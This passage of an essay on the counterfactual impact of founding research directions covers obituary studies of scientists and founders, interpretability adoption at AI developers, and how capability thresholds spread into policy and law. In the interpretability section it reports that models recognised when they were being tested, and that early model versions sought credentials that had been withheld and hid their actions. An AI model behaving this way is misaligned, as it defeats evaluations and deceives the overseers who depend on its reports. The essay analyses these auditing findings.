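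This is good evidence against the single comparison in small fields but weaker evidence for the replacement-level view. Someone tossing a coin would also choose field A about half the time, so a matching percentage doesn't show that a view's recommendation was right in each run. The simulation assumes that every vacancy fills immediately and that employers can tell who is best. In reality, each step in the chain can take months, and the chain breaks if a runner-up gives up on the field.

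AI safety is a small field, and each research direction within it has even fewer people. Someone choosing between a direction with ten researchers and one with several hundred may well find that nobody comparable is available to work on the smaller one. This is a reason to expect that they would do the work much better than the next-best person, but it isn't enough on its own to expect a larger impact.

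### Nobody advertises for a founder

All four views start from a job that exists whether or not a particular person takes it. A new research direction has no such post and no shortlist of other candidates, and someone else might think of it in a month, in ten years or never.

The earlier formula for a later version of a direction, wG + (w − w′)(T − G), shows how much this matters. Suppose the useful horizon T is five years, the person's work is worth 1 unit a year, and the replacement's would be worth 10% less. If an employee's post would take three months to fill, 0.25 units are lost to the delay and about 0.5 to the weaker work afterwards. For a founder with a rediscovery rate of 0.1 per year, 3.9 units are lost to the delay and 0.1 to the weaker work. A founder's impact therefore depends mostly on how long the next founder would take, rather than on how good the replacement would be, which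 is the larger factor for an employee.

The replacement-level view doesn't help much here either. The nearest equivalent to the last person hired is the weakest founder a funder would still support, and that person would probably start something else. Comparing the actual founder with that person helps us judge how well the funder spent its money, which is part of the question of displacement, but doesn't help us estimate when someone else would have started this direction.

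Sometimes a funder asks for work on a particular question and receives two good applications. Without the winner, it could have funded the other applicant, and the direction might have started only a few weeks later. Some incubators, such as Charity Entrepreneurship, go further by choosing ideas for new charities and then recruiting people to found them. A founder recruited this way gets the idea started only slightly sooner, though they may carry it out much better than the next candidate would have.

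Funders also see proposals that never become public, so they can judge better than founders whether anybody else was close. A founder can ask them the same question that 80,000 Hours recommends asking employers. If a funder has seen nothing similar in three years, that is decent evidence of a low rediscovery rate. The evidence is not conclusive, because the next founder might have been an employee at an AI developer who didn't need a grant.

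An employee can also do work that a replacement would not have done. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that a civil servant who knows a policy area well can often make the case for a new piece of work and then do it. It gives the hypothetical example of a member of a pandemic-planning team who proposes planning for laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks. The colleagues all agree, but none of them had thought of it. If that civil servant had never joined, somebody else would have filled the post, but the plan might still have covered only natural outbreaks. Similarly, OpenAI could have hired another researcher instead of Christiano, but that researcher would not necessarily have worked on human feedback.

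### When a leading scientist dies

Economists have studied what happens when leading scientists die unexpectedly. Nobody can remove founders at random to see who replaces them, but the timing of a sudden death has little to do with how the person's research was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; journal version 2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. It compared 5,267 medical-school researchers who had coauthored papers with them to similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had not died. It weighted each paper by how often its journal is cited.

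After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5–8%. The lower figure leaves out papers written jointly with the dead scientist. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. Interrupted projects can't explain most of the decline, because the average coauthor had last published with the scientist more than nine years before the death.

Lost connections don't seem to explain it either. Coauthors of scientists who sat on government grant panels, or who had published with panel members, did not lose noticeably more than others. The quarter of coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost an additional tenth or so, and coauthors of heavily cited scientists also seemed to lose more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

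Each of these scientists had 47 such coauthors on average, so a fall of 5–8% equals the yearly output of roughly two to four typical coauthors. This gives some idea of how far a founder's own papers can understate their impact. But the study followed only coauthors, and the field as a whole may have lost much less if other researchers took up the same problems.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to subfields after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, some suddenly and some after long illnesses. For each paper from the scientist's laboratory in the five years before the death, an algorithm found other papers on closely related topics, and the economists treated each such cluster as a subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still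 alive. They left out the leading scientists' own papers, so the results show only how other people responded.

After the death, past collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these subfields, while people who had never collaborated with the dead scientist published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish clearly from zero. The non-collaborators' output grew gradually and took about five years to make up fully for the collaborators' decline.

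Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield and had not been the dead scientist's direct competitors. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's papers. Their work was also unusually influential. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise.

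A dominant scientist can keep others out of a field, though this rarely seems to be deliberate. Only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on a government grant panel, and only three others had edited a journal. But the increase in newcomers after a scientist's death was about 13% where the scientist had been cited more than the median. Where they had been cited less, it was about 4%, which is not clearly different from zero. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders prefer not to challenge such a prominent scientist.

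The dead scientist's collaborators may also have kept newcomers out. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, newcomers increased by about 14% where few or no collaborators sat on grant panels, and did not increase where more did. The second group is small and the estimate is imprecise. If the pattern is real, it could matter in AI safety, where a founder whose opinion Coefficient Giving trusts may discourage rival approaches without meaning to.

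This gives some support to Merton's argument that whoever is first forestalls others, but the measured effect is small. An 8.6% increase after the death means outsiders had been producing about 8% less than they otherwise would have. That is far too little to explain a complete absence of rivals, unless new directions are much easier to dominate than established fields. They might be, since one person can easily write half the papers on a question that three people study.

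It also doesn't follow that the fields were better off without their leaders. The newcomers did not publish more overall, but wrote more in these subfields and less in others. Eminent scientists may also be past their most productive years by the time they die. Azoulay and colleagues add that a leader who controls access to a new field may help it, because newcomers then share assumptions and methods and can build on each other's work. The chance to shape a field might also encourage people to risk starting one. They did not test either possibility.

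### When a company loses its founder

Founders of research directions often run organisations, so research on companies is also relevant. *Dead Founders*, a blog post by Lien (2008), describes an early study by the economist Hans Hvide, which found that a founder's death had a barely noticeable effect on a new firm's performance. Lien interpreted this to mean that founders matter because they discover an opportunity and get the firm started, and that other people can manage it about as well afterwards.

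With more data, Hvide came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) used records of all limited companies founded in Norway between 1999 and 2007. They looked at 16,127 firms that had at least one employee in their first year and a majority owner, and found 205 whose majority owner had died by the end of 2010. They matched each with a similar firm started in the same year whose founder was still alive.

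The two groups of firms had been doing equally well before the deaths. Afterwards, sales at the firms that had lost their founders were about 51% lower on average, counting the sales of closed firms as zero. Survival was 13 percentage points lower in the first two years and 14 points lower in the third to fifth. Becker and Hvide found no recovery, though they had expected one after an initial dip. The effect was large for firms up to about seven years old and weaker for older ones. It was also large for firms with up to eight employees, with no clear effect among bigger ones.

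They also checked whether any sudden change of leadership would have done the same damage. The deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms did much more harm than the deaths of other chief executives. The deaths of minority owners had little or no effect, even when they also worked for the firm. Most of the harm came from the deaths of founders who had worked at the firm. So Lien's distinction between starting a firm and managing it fits poorly here, because the founders seem to have been hard to replace in the daily running of the business too.

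The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and finds the same pattern. Small startups did worse mainly because more of them closed, while larger ones mostly grew more slowly, with sales about 60% lower on average.

American data suggest that a founder's first colleagues are hard to replace too. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) also used premature deaths, but counted everybody who worked at a firm in its first year as part of the founding team. Losing any of them hurt the firm for at least ten years, though losing a founder hurt more, and hiring did not repair the damage. This fits poorly with the Norwegian result on minority owners who worked for the firm, perhaps because that sample was much smaller. If the American result is right, some of what people attribute to a founder is due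 to the first few colleagues.

Other evidence suggests that companies sometimes do better without their founders. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied venture-backed startups. Startups that replace their founders tend to do worse, but that may be because investors replace the founders of struggling firms. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 American states' laws on whether employees may join a competitor. These changes affected how easily a startup could hire an outside executive, but had no obvious connection with the founder's ability. On this comparison, replacing the founder improved performance.

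The two findings are compatible. A founder may die without warning while still holding most of the firm's knowledge and contacts, whereas investors choose when to replace a founder and can find a successor first. The startups they fund are also expected to grow quickly, which requires skills an inventive founder may lack. This suggests that the founder of a safety organisation may be very hard to replace in the first few years and fairly easy to replace later, especially if there is time for a handover.

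### Founders who never began

All these scientists had already started something when they died. A dead scientist leaves behind papers, former students and a name for the problem, so other people can continue the work. If the founder of a research direction had never begun, there would have been nothing to continue. By this reasoning, the studies understate what the world would lose without the founder.

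In other ways they overstate it. After five years of running a firm, a founder knows every customer and has built the business around his or her own habits. No successor can learn all that in a month, so the firm suffers. But the founder didn't have this knowledge at the start either. Somebody else who had started instead would have built up their own knowledge and wouldn't have had to take over a business designed for another person.

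The studies also measure losses to a firm or a subfield, which can be very different from losses to the world. When a small building company closes, it loses all its sales, but its customers hire other builders and the town still gets nearly as many kitchens. Similarly, an AI safety nonprofit could collapse after losing its founder while its staff continued the same research at an AI developer. The collapse would show that the organisation depended on its founder, but not that the research direction did.

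The effect sizes, such as the 20.7% fall in collaborators' papers, don't translate into a rediscovery rate either. The closest figure to a replacement time is the five years that newcomers took to make up for the collaborators' decline, and it comes from established subfields with plenty of potential entrants. If anything similar holds for a young research direction, there would be little replacement within one year and a good deal within ten. This is only a rough guide, because the newcomers were entering a subject whose importance was already clear, while someone who starts a new direction has to see its importance first.

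Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Measuring everything a star scientist gave to a field would also require knowing what the field gained while the scientist was alive, and they can't think of an experiment that would show this.

A funder could estimate how often someone else would have founded a direction by looking back at proposals it only just accepted or only just rejected, and checking how many of the rejected ideas someone else took up within five years. The count would have to be limited to rejected founders who gave up, since many people go ahead with less money or find another funder. The funder would also have to decide in advance what counts as the same idea. Even a few dozen cases would give a more direct estimate of the rediscovery rate than any number of obituaries, and the main requirement is access to funders' files.

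## How long a new direction takes to reach AI developers: the case of interpretability

A new research direction does little good until somebody uses it. The adoption lag, the time from a direction's first clear statement to its use by AI developers or governments, can cancel much of what founders gain by starting early. Interpretability is a good case for measuring this lag because Anthropic has published both how it used the methods and how it decided whether to release its models.

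### What the lag does to the time gained

If use begins L years after founding, whoever the founder is, T − L replaces T in the earlier formula, and the expected time gained becomes

(1 − e^(−r(T − L))) / r

With r = 0.1 and T = 5, a lag of two years cuts the time gained from 3.9 years to 2.6. At r = 0.5, the same lag cuts it only from 1.8 years to 1.6, because the lag removes the last two years of the horizon, and by then somebody else would probably have started.

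Founders can sometimes shorten their own lag, for example by taking jobs at a developer. If their work comes into use after one year and a later founder's would have taken two, they gain 3.6 years instead of 2.6.

The lag may also be shorter for a direction founded later. A developer might ignore a method until it has a problem the method solves, then adopt it within months. Two founders who started three years apart could therefore see developers adopt their work in the same month. The earlier start would not have sped up adoption, though the three extra years of research might have made the method better.

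### Seventeen years in medicine

Adoption lags are best studied in medicine, where researchers often write that new evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) looked at 135 recent articles that cite the source of this figure. 77 of them repeated the figure, and another 28 cited the source for the general point that the process takes too long.

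The 17-year figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a 2000 review by Balas and Boren. They took nine procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography, and divided each one's current rate of use by the number of years since its landmark trial. Use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year on average, so a procedure would take 15.6 years to reach a rate of 50%. Evidence took at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for doctors to act on it. According to *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), Balas and Boren got the 17 years by adding up other researchers' figures for separate stages.

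The nine procedures differed a great deal. Cholesterol screening had reached 65% eleven years after its trial, but clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached only 20% after eighteen. At a steady pace, the first would take about 8 years to reach 50% and the second 45. Averaging the nine times gives about 20 years, while averaging the nine yearly rates gives 15.6. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report, gave the lag as "about 15 to 20 years" without mentioning any of this uncertainty.

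Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that measured lags in health research, but few of them were comparable. Three groups of researchers had arrived at 17 years by measuring different parts of the process. The value of research depends heavily on the length of the lag. In a study of British research on heart disease, the yearly return from better health was 13% with a lag of 10 years, 9% with 17 years and 6% with 25 years.

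Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, traced seven treatments and health policies from discovery to widespread use in Britain and found that this took 18 to 49 years. They counted from when somebody first defined the intervention and chose it for testing, but they admit that any starting point is partly arbitrary. They timed the case of smoking in two ways, with different starting and end points, and got 26 and 39 years. A later study of five cancer-control practices, which *So what?* summarises, counted from publication and found lags of 13 to 21 years.

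The Covid vaccines show the same problem at the other extreme. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how the wait could shrink from 17 years to 17 months. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but research on the messenger-RNA technique used in some of them had begun around thirty years earlier.

AI developers should adopt a finished method much faster than hospitals do. They don't have to run trials on patients or persuade thousands of doctors, and only a few companies train the most capable models. The medical figures are therefore a poor guide to the lag in AI, but anyone measuring it must still choose, as in medicine, which events mark its start and end.

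### Signs of adoption, from weak to strong

The end point is harder to date than the start because outsiders rarely see what a developer does. They have to rely on public evidence, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by a developer's researchers | They know the work | Researchers cite much that they never use |
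| Joint papers | The developer's staff spent time on it | The company may never apply the result |
| Hires | The company will pay for the skill | The new staff may end up on other projects |
| Mentions in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models | Staff tried the method on a real model | The result may have had no effect |
| Contracts | The company pays outsiders for the work | It may mainly want the good publicity |
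| A release decision that changed | The result mattered | Other evidence might have led to the same decision |

A developer can also use a method without telling anyone. The 2025 blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of unpublished safety work at large developers. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work is never published, and the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Lack of time probably explains more of this than secrecy does, as the post concedes, but in either case outside observers may not know about the work.

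A developer can use a method before publishing it. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, which it had already used to audit an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A lag measured from public documents is therefore an upper limit on the time to first use. It may still be shorter than the time to consequential use, because a company has a strong incentive to publicize safety work even if that work changed nothing.

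### From image recognition to a pre-release audit

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published the first of the "Circuits" articles. They argued that people can understand a trained neural network by studying its parts. In a network that recognises images, they found neurons that respond to curves, wheels or windows, and traced the connections that let a later neuron detect cars from their wheels and windows. Olah co-founded Anthropic the following year, and his team there began studying language models.

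The keyword count of interpretability preprints rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. This is a weak sign of adoption, because researchers can write more preprints without developers doing anything differently. The growth is also less remarkable given that, from 2021 to 2025, a broader count of safety preprints multiplied by almost eleven, while interpretability preprints multiplied by about nine and a half.

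Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. Anthropic worried that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The model sometimes said so, but it might also recognise a test without saying so, and nobody could tell this from its behaviour.

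In 2023, two teams working in parallel had applied sparse autoencoders, a kind of concept dictionary, to language models. The auditors trained one on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, several of the concepts whose activity had grown most were about fake, fictional or machine-generated text.

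A second method exaggerates whatever training has changed. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the auditors adjusted the scores with the formula

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where the old score comes from an earlier model. At α = 0 this is simply the new model, and at α = 1 the change counts twice. The amplified model called the scenarios tests more often, and sometimes earlier in its answer.

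The auditors then suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, though even at its worst it behaved no worse than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part, but not all, of the model's improvement over those two on some tests. It would have been very hard to separate this effect from real improvement by observing behaviour alone.

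The lag depends on the starting point as much here as in medicine. The audit came five and a half years after the first Circuits article and two years after the 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders. Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability start-up Goodfire had published the amplification method only months before the audit, also in 2025. So a developer with an interpretability team can pick up a new technique within months. Researchers presumably spent most of the five and a half years getting the methods to work on large language models, and some of it waiting for models worth auditing.

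### Whether the audits changed a decision

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with the ASL-3 safeguards defined in its frontier safety policy. To explain this choice, it cited tests of dangerous capabilities, many of which showed the model outperforming Claude Opus 4.1. The company couldn't rule out the risks that require those safeguards. Anthropic says in general terms that its testing informed the release, but it doesn't mention the audit of the model's internals in its account of the decision.

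Interpretability contributed more directly to a deployment decision in February 2026. Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review, before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), people from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. In one, a behavioural audit, they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, much as in 2025. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and Anthropic did.

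I would rank a review that could have stopped the model above a mention in a system card, even though the review stopped nothing. But it missed the worst behaviour. In later internal use, early versions of the model looked for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. Interpretability helped to explain these episodes afterwards. Internal features for concealment and manipulation were active while the model hid its actions, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic later decided not to offer the model to the general public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic had measured by testing it on real software.

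Interpretability methods became routine during 2026. Anthropic's summary of its June tests of Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model is aware, when it acts recklessly, that it is crossing a line. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the company's alignment assessment among its formal grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and the system cards describe work on model internals as part of that assessment.

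Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but for another reason. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

By November, Anthropic was scoring audit transcripts for internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped something it did. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the 2025 audit had tried to measure that effect. Without such a measurement, readers can't tell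 how far to discount the other safety tests, and the percentage alone is little help in deciding whether to release the model.

One developer is publicly known to use interpretability regularly in its risk assessments, but there is no publicly known case in which it changed a release. If adoption means a changed release, the lag is already more than six and a half years. A reassuring audit could also have led the company to release a model sooner than it otherwise would have, but outsiders can't check whether this happened.

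### Adoption by companies that do not employ the founders

All of this happened at Anthropic, which Olah co-founded. His move there probably shortened the lag, so it is part of his impact. We can learn much less from Anthropic's case about whether other developers find the direction worth using, because nobody at Anthropic had to be persuaded by an outsider.

Even when Anthropic used Goodfire's method, the two companies already had a connection, because Anthropic had invested in the start-up that spring. OpenAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 in 2024, after Olah had left the company, but they did so as research rather than as part of a release process.

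Google DeepMind is a better test. It isn't a perfectly independent one, because Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, had worked with Olah at Anthropic. In July 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, after a simpler method had done better than they did at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

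The simpler method was the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), a DeepMind paper, reports that its research informed probes that monitor public use of Gemini for misuse. This ranks high as evidence of adoption because Gemini is a live product from a company that Olah didn't found. But Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had described probes in 2016, four years before the Circuits articles, so most of the credit for this use belongs to an older line of work.

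### Whether developers would have paid for it anyway

The sceptics' argument that customers would have made companies pay for interpretability is partly right, because there was some demand before 2020. The American military research agency DARPA started a programme on explainable AI in 2017, and banks and hospitals wanted to know why a model had turned down a loan or flagged a scan. Tools such as LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) served them by estimating how much each input contributed to a particular answer, which doesn't require understanding the inside of the network. Customers have since bought language models in large numbers, although nobody can explain in detail how those models work. Customer demand alone would probably have led to better explanations of single answers, not to research on circuits.

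In one rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI, and all three ranked far ahead of everyone else. Commercial pressure should push all developers in roughly the same direction, so these differences fit the view that the interests of a few researchers and leaders decide what a company studies, although citations also depend on a company's size and publishing habits.

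The sceptics could make a better case by pointing to the developers' own needs. Once models can detect tests, a company that wants to predict how its model will behave has to look inside it, whatever its customers want. Developers would then have used whatever methods existed. Some would have existed without Olah's group, including probes and the steering methods that several teams found independently. But developers might have lacked the detailed dictionary of concepts, which took years to develop, so a company could not have produced it within months of needing it.

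People who credit the founders point out how few began the work and how little money they had. The first Circuits article had six authors, and one tally of published grants for interpretability comes to only about $1 million. The small number of people suggests a low rediscovery rate. The small sum is more ambiguous, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid many of the researchers directly and investors put $50 million into Goodfire. As the sceptics say, companies were evidently willing to fund the work, although Olah was among the people who made that decision at Anthropic.

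A rediscovery rate of 0.1 per year from 2020 seems a reasonable guess for the project of taking networks apart into concepts and circuits. For the looser description "reading a model's internal activity to check on it", 0.3 is more likely too low than too high, because other people were already doing it. The calculation of time gained uses a horizon of eight years from the first Circuits article, ending in early 2028, and a lag of five and a half years. The second column below assumes that a latecomer's lag would have been only three years because of better models and tools, but that no developer would have audited a model's internals before late 2025.

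| Rediscovery rate | Time gained if everybody has the same lag | Time gained if a latecomer needs three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.3 | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |

The shorter lag for latecomers reduces the time the founders gained by about a fifth at the lower rate and by more than half at the higher one. The time gained is measured in years of use at a single developer. No audit is known to have changed a release so far, so most of the value of those years would have to come from audits between now and 2028.

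## How an idea reaches company policy and law: capability thresholds

Capability thresholds spread much further from their origin than interpretability did. The developer that uses interpretability most openly is one Chris Olah helped to found. A company that adopts capability thresholds names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Between 2023 and 2026 the idea went from a small nonprofit into the frontier safety policies of several large developers, and then into a European code and the laws of three American states. Many other people were pressing companies and governments to act on AI in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of this spread the idea's founders caused.

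### Testing a single cause

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask why a particular war began or law passed. They have only one case and can't compare averages, so they use process tracing. They split the causal claim into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If a nonprofit's proposal shaped a law, its drafters must have had some way of learning about the proposal before they finished the law. Failing this test nearly rules the claim out, but passing it proves little, because the drafters will have come across many proposals.

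A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, such as a drafter's note thanking the nonprofit for the text. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing such a test strongly supports an explanation and weakens its rivals without ruling them out. Failing it weakens the explanation but doesn't eliminate it, since most drafters don't write such notes.

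Probabilities make the difference clearer. The odds that the claim is true change by the ratio between the chance of seeing the evidence if it is true and the chance of seeing it if it is false. The percentages here are only illustrations:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds if the evidence turns up | Odds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | × 0.13 |
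| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | × 15 | × 0.71 |

Three independent pieces of hoop evidence raise even odds to about four to one, while a single smoking gun raises them to fifteen to one.

Even conclusive evidence of influence doesn't establish counterfactual impact, so at each step we also need to look for other causes that would have produced the same text. For AI rules, the main candidates are older risk regulation, plans the developers already had, and public pressure after ChatGPT's release.

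Which part of the idea a company or legislature adopts also matters. It can adopt the name, the structure (thresholds, tests and matching safeguards), or the binding content, meaning the requirements that force someone to act differently when a model crosses a threshold.

### The first company policy

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked out the idea with advisers in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, and called the result a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists five parts of such a policy. A developer should state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it needs, how it will test for warning signs, and whether it will pause if the protections fall short. It should also let outsiders check that it follows the policy. METR credits Paul Christiano, who co-invented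 learning from human feedback, with much of the content and design. It thanks METR's Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

METR published this account on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy, the first from any company, took effect on 19 September. On the public dates alone, the claim that METR came first fails a hoop test. But METR had been consulting several parties before it published, and in announcing its policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework and said it had inspired the company's approach. That is close to smoking-gun evidence, because a company has little reason to give others credit for its own policy. It is also better evidence than METR's later statement that it introduced the concept, since founders' accounts of their own originality are unreliable.

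METR did not have to win over strangers, though. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders.

Some of the structure is much older than METR. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. People inside three large developers were also already close to the idea. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Christiano was a co-author, so the paper isn't an independent discovery.

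Public pressure alone seems to have produced something vaguer. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release and invest in security, but they set no thresholds and did not say when they would stop. The comparison is imperfect because the companies might have become more specific anyway as the science of testing improved.

Politicians picked up the phrase "responsible scaling" very early. METR's page cites a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, that had already discussed it. The senator was probably Scott Wiener, who later wrote both of California's main bills on the subject.

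### Other developers and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Neither company used METR's term, "responsible scaling policy". OpenAI had explained in October 2023 that it preferred "risk-informed development" because a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger. OpenAI had therefore considered METR's idea, and it kept the structure but rejected the term. A search for only that term would miss this adoption.

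Anthropic (2026) counts both frameworks among its own policy's successes because they followed "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months later. The British government also contributed. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it put "responsible capability scaling" first in a guide to good practice. The summit gave companies a reason to publish something, and METR and Anthropic had already supplied a model of what to publish.

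The same combination produced a much wider commitment at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, by the February 2025 summit in France. The UK government said that in extreme cases the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

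The Seoul commitment closely matches METR's limits, protections and willingness to pause. A forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, described it as a promise to "make responsible scaling policies". The White House commitments, made ten months earlier, contained nothing like it. Later that year, METR's *Common Elements* compared company policies with the Seoul text and found three detailed policies with these elements, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had come out after the White House commitments and before the Seoul ones. It seems very likely that the Seoul drafters worked from those policies, although nobody has published the drafting history.

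Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, but far fewer adopted the substance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of those policies had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven had both, about a third of the signatories. Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies had no capability thresholds and dealt mainly with risks in particular uses.

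METR's most distinctive contribution, a proposed threshold for autonomous replication, spread the least. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt without human help. By the end of 2025, Magic, a small company that makes coding models, was the only one of the twelve companies that named it among its listed risks. Most of the others covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and five covered automated AI research, all of which many people worried about independently of METR. The claim that METR determined what companies measure therefore fails a smoking-gun test, which modestly weakens it. This does not affect the case that METR determined the overall structure of their policies.

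### From company policy to law

The lags in this table run from Anthropic's first policy:

| Step | Date | Lag | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | 3 months | Safeguards before release, and at the highest level during development |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 8 months | Thresholds and a promise to stop, both voluntary |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | 22 months | Measurable risk tiers, and no going ahead if the risk is unacceptable |
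| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in effect January 2026 | 24 and 27 months | A published framework that the company must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect January 2027 | 39 months | A published framework and quick reports of incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | 39 and 51 months | A published framework and yearly independent audits |

The European Union would have regulated AI by level of risk even without METR, since the European Commission had proposed its AI Act on that principle in April 2021. The final act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the experts who chaired the code's drafting. Their deputies included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a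 research institute that began working on frontier AI rules before the first company policy.

According to the passage METR quotes, a company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The last requirement seems to be borrowed from Anthropic's policy, which had always defined the next level of safeguards before any model needed it. Ordinary product regulation deals mostly with the product being inspected. So METR's idea probably had little effect on whether Europe regulated these models, but considerably more effect on how it regulated them.

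California's law, SB 53, followed an earlier bill by Wiener. That 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols, a way to shut a model down completely, and outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. The group published its final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener amended SB 53 a month later to require published safety protocols. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such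 law in the United States.

The best official evidence on the bill's origins is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. It names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as inspirations, but not METR or any company's policy. This is only slight evidence against METR's influence, because two of the three inspirations came after the company policies and could have carried the idea from them into the bill. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group from the AI safety community, was one of its sponsors.

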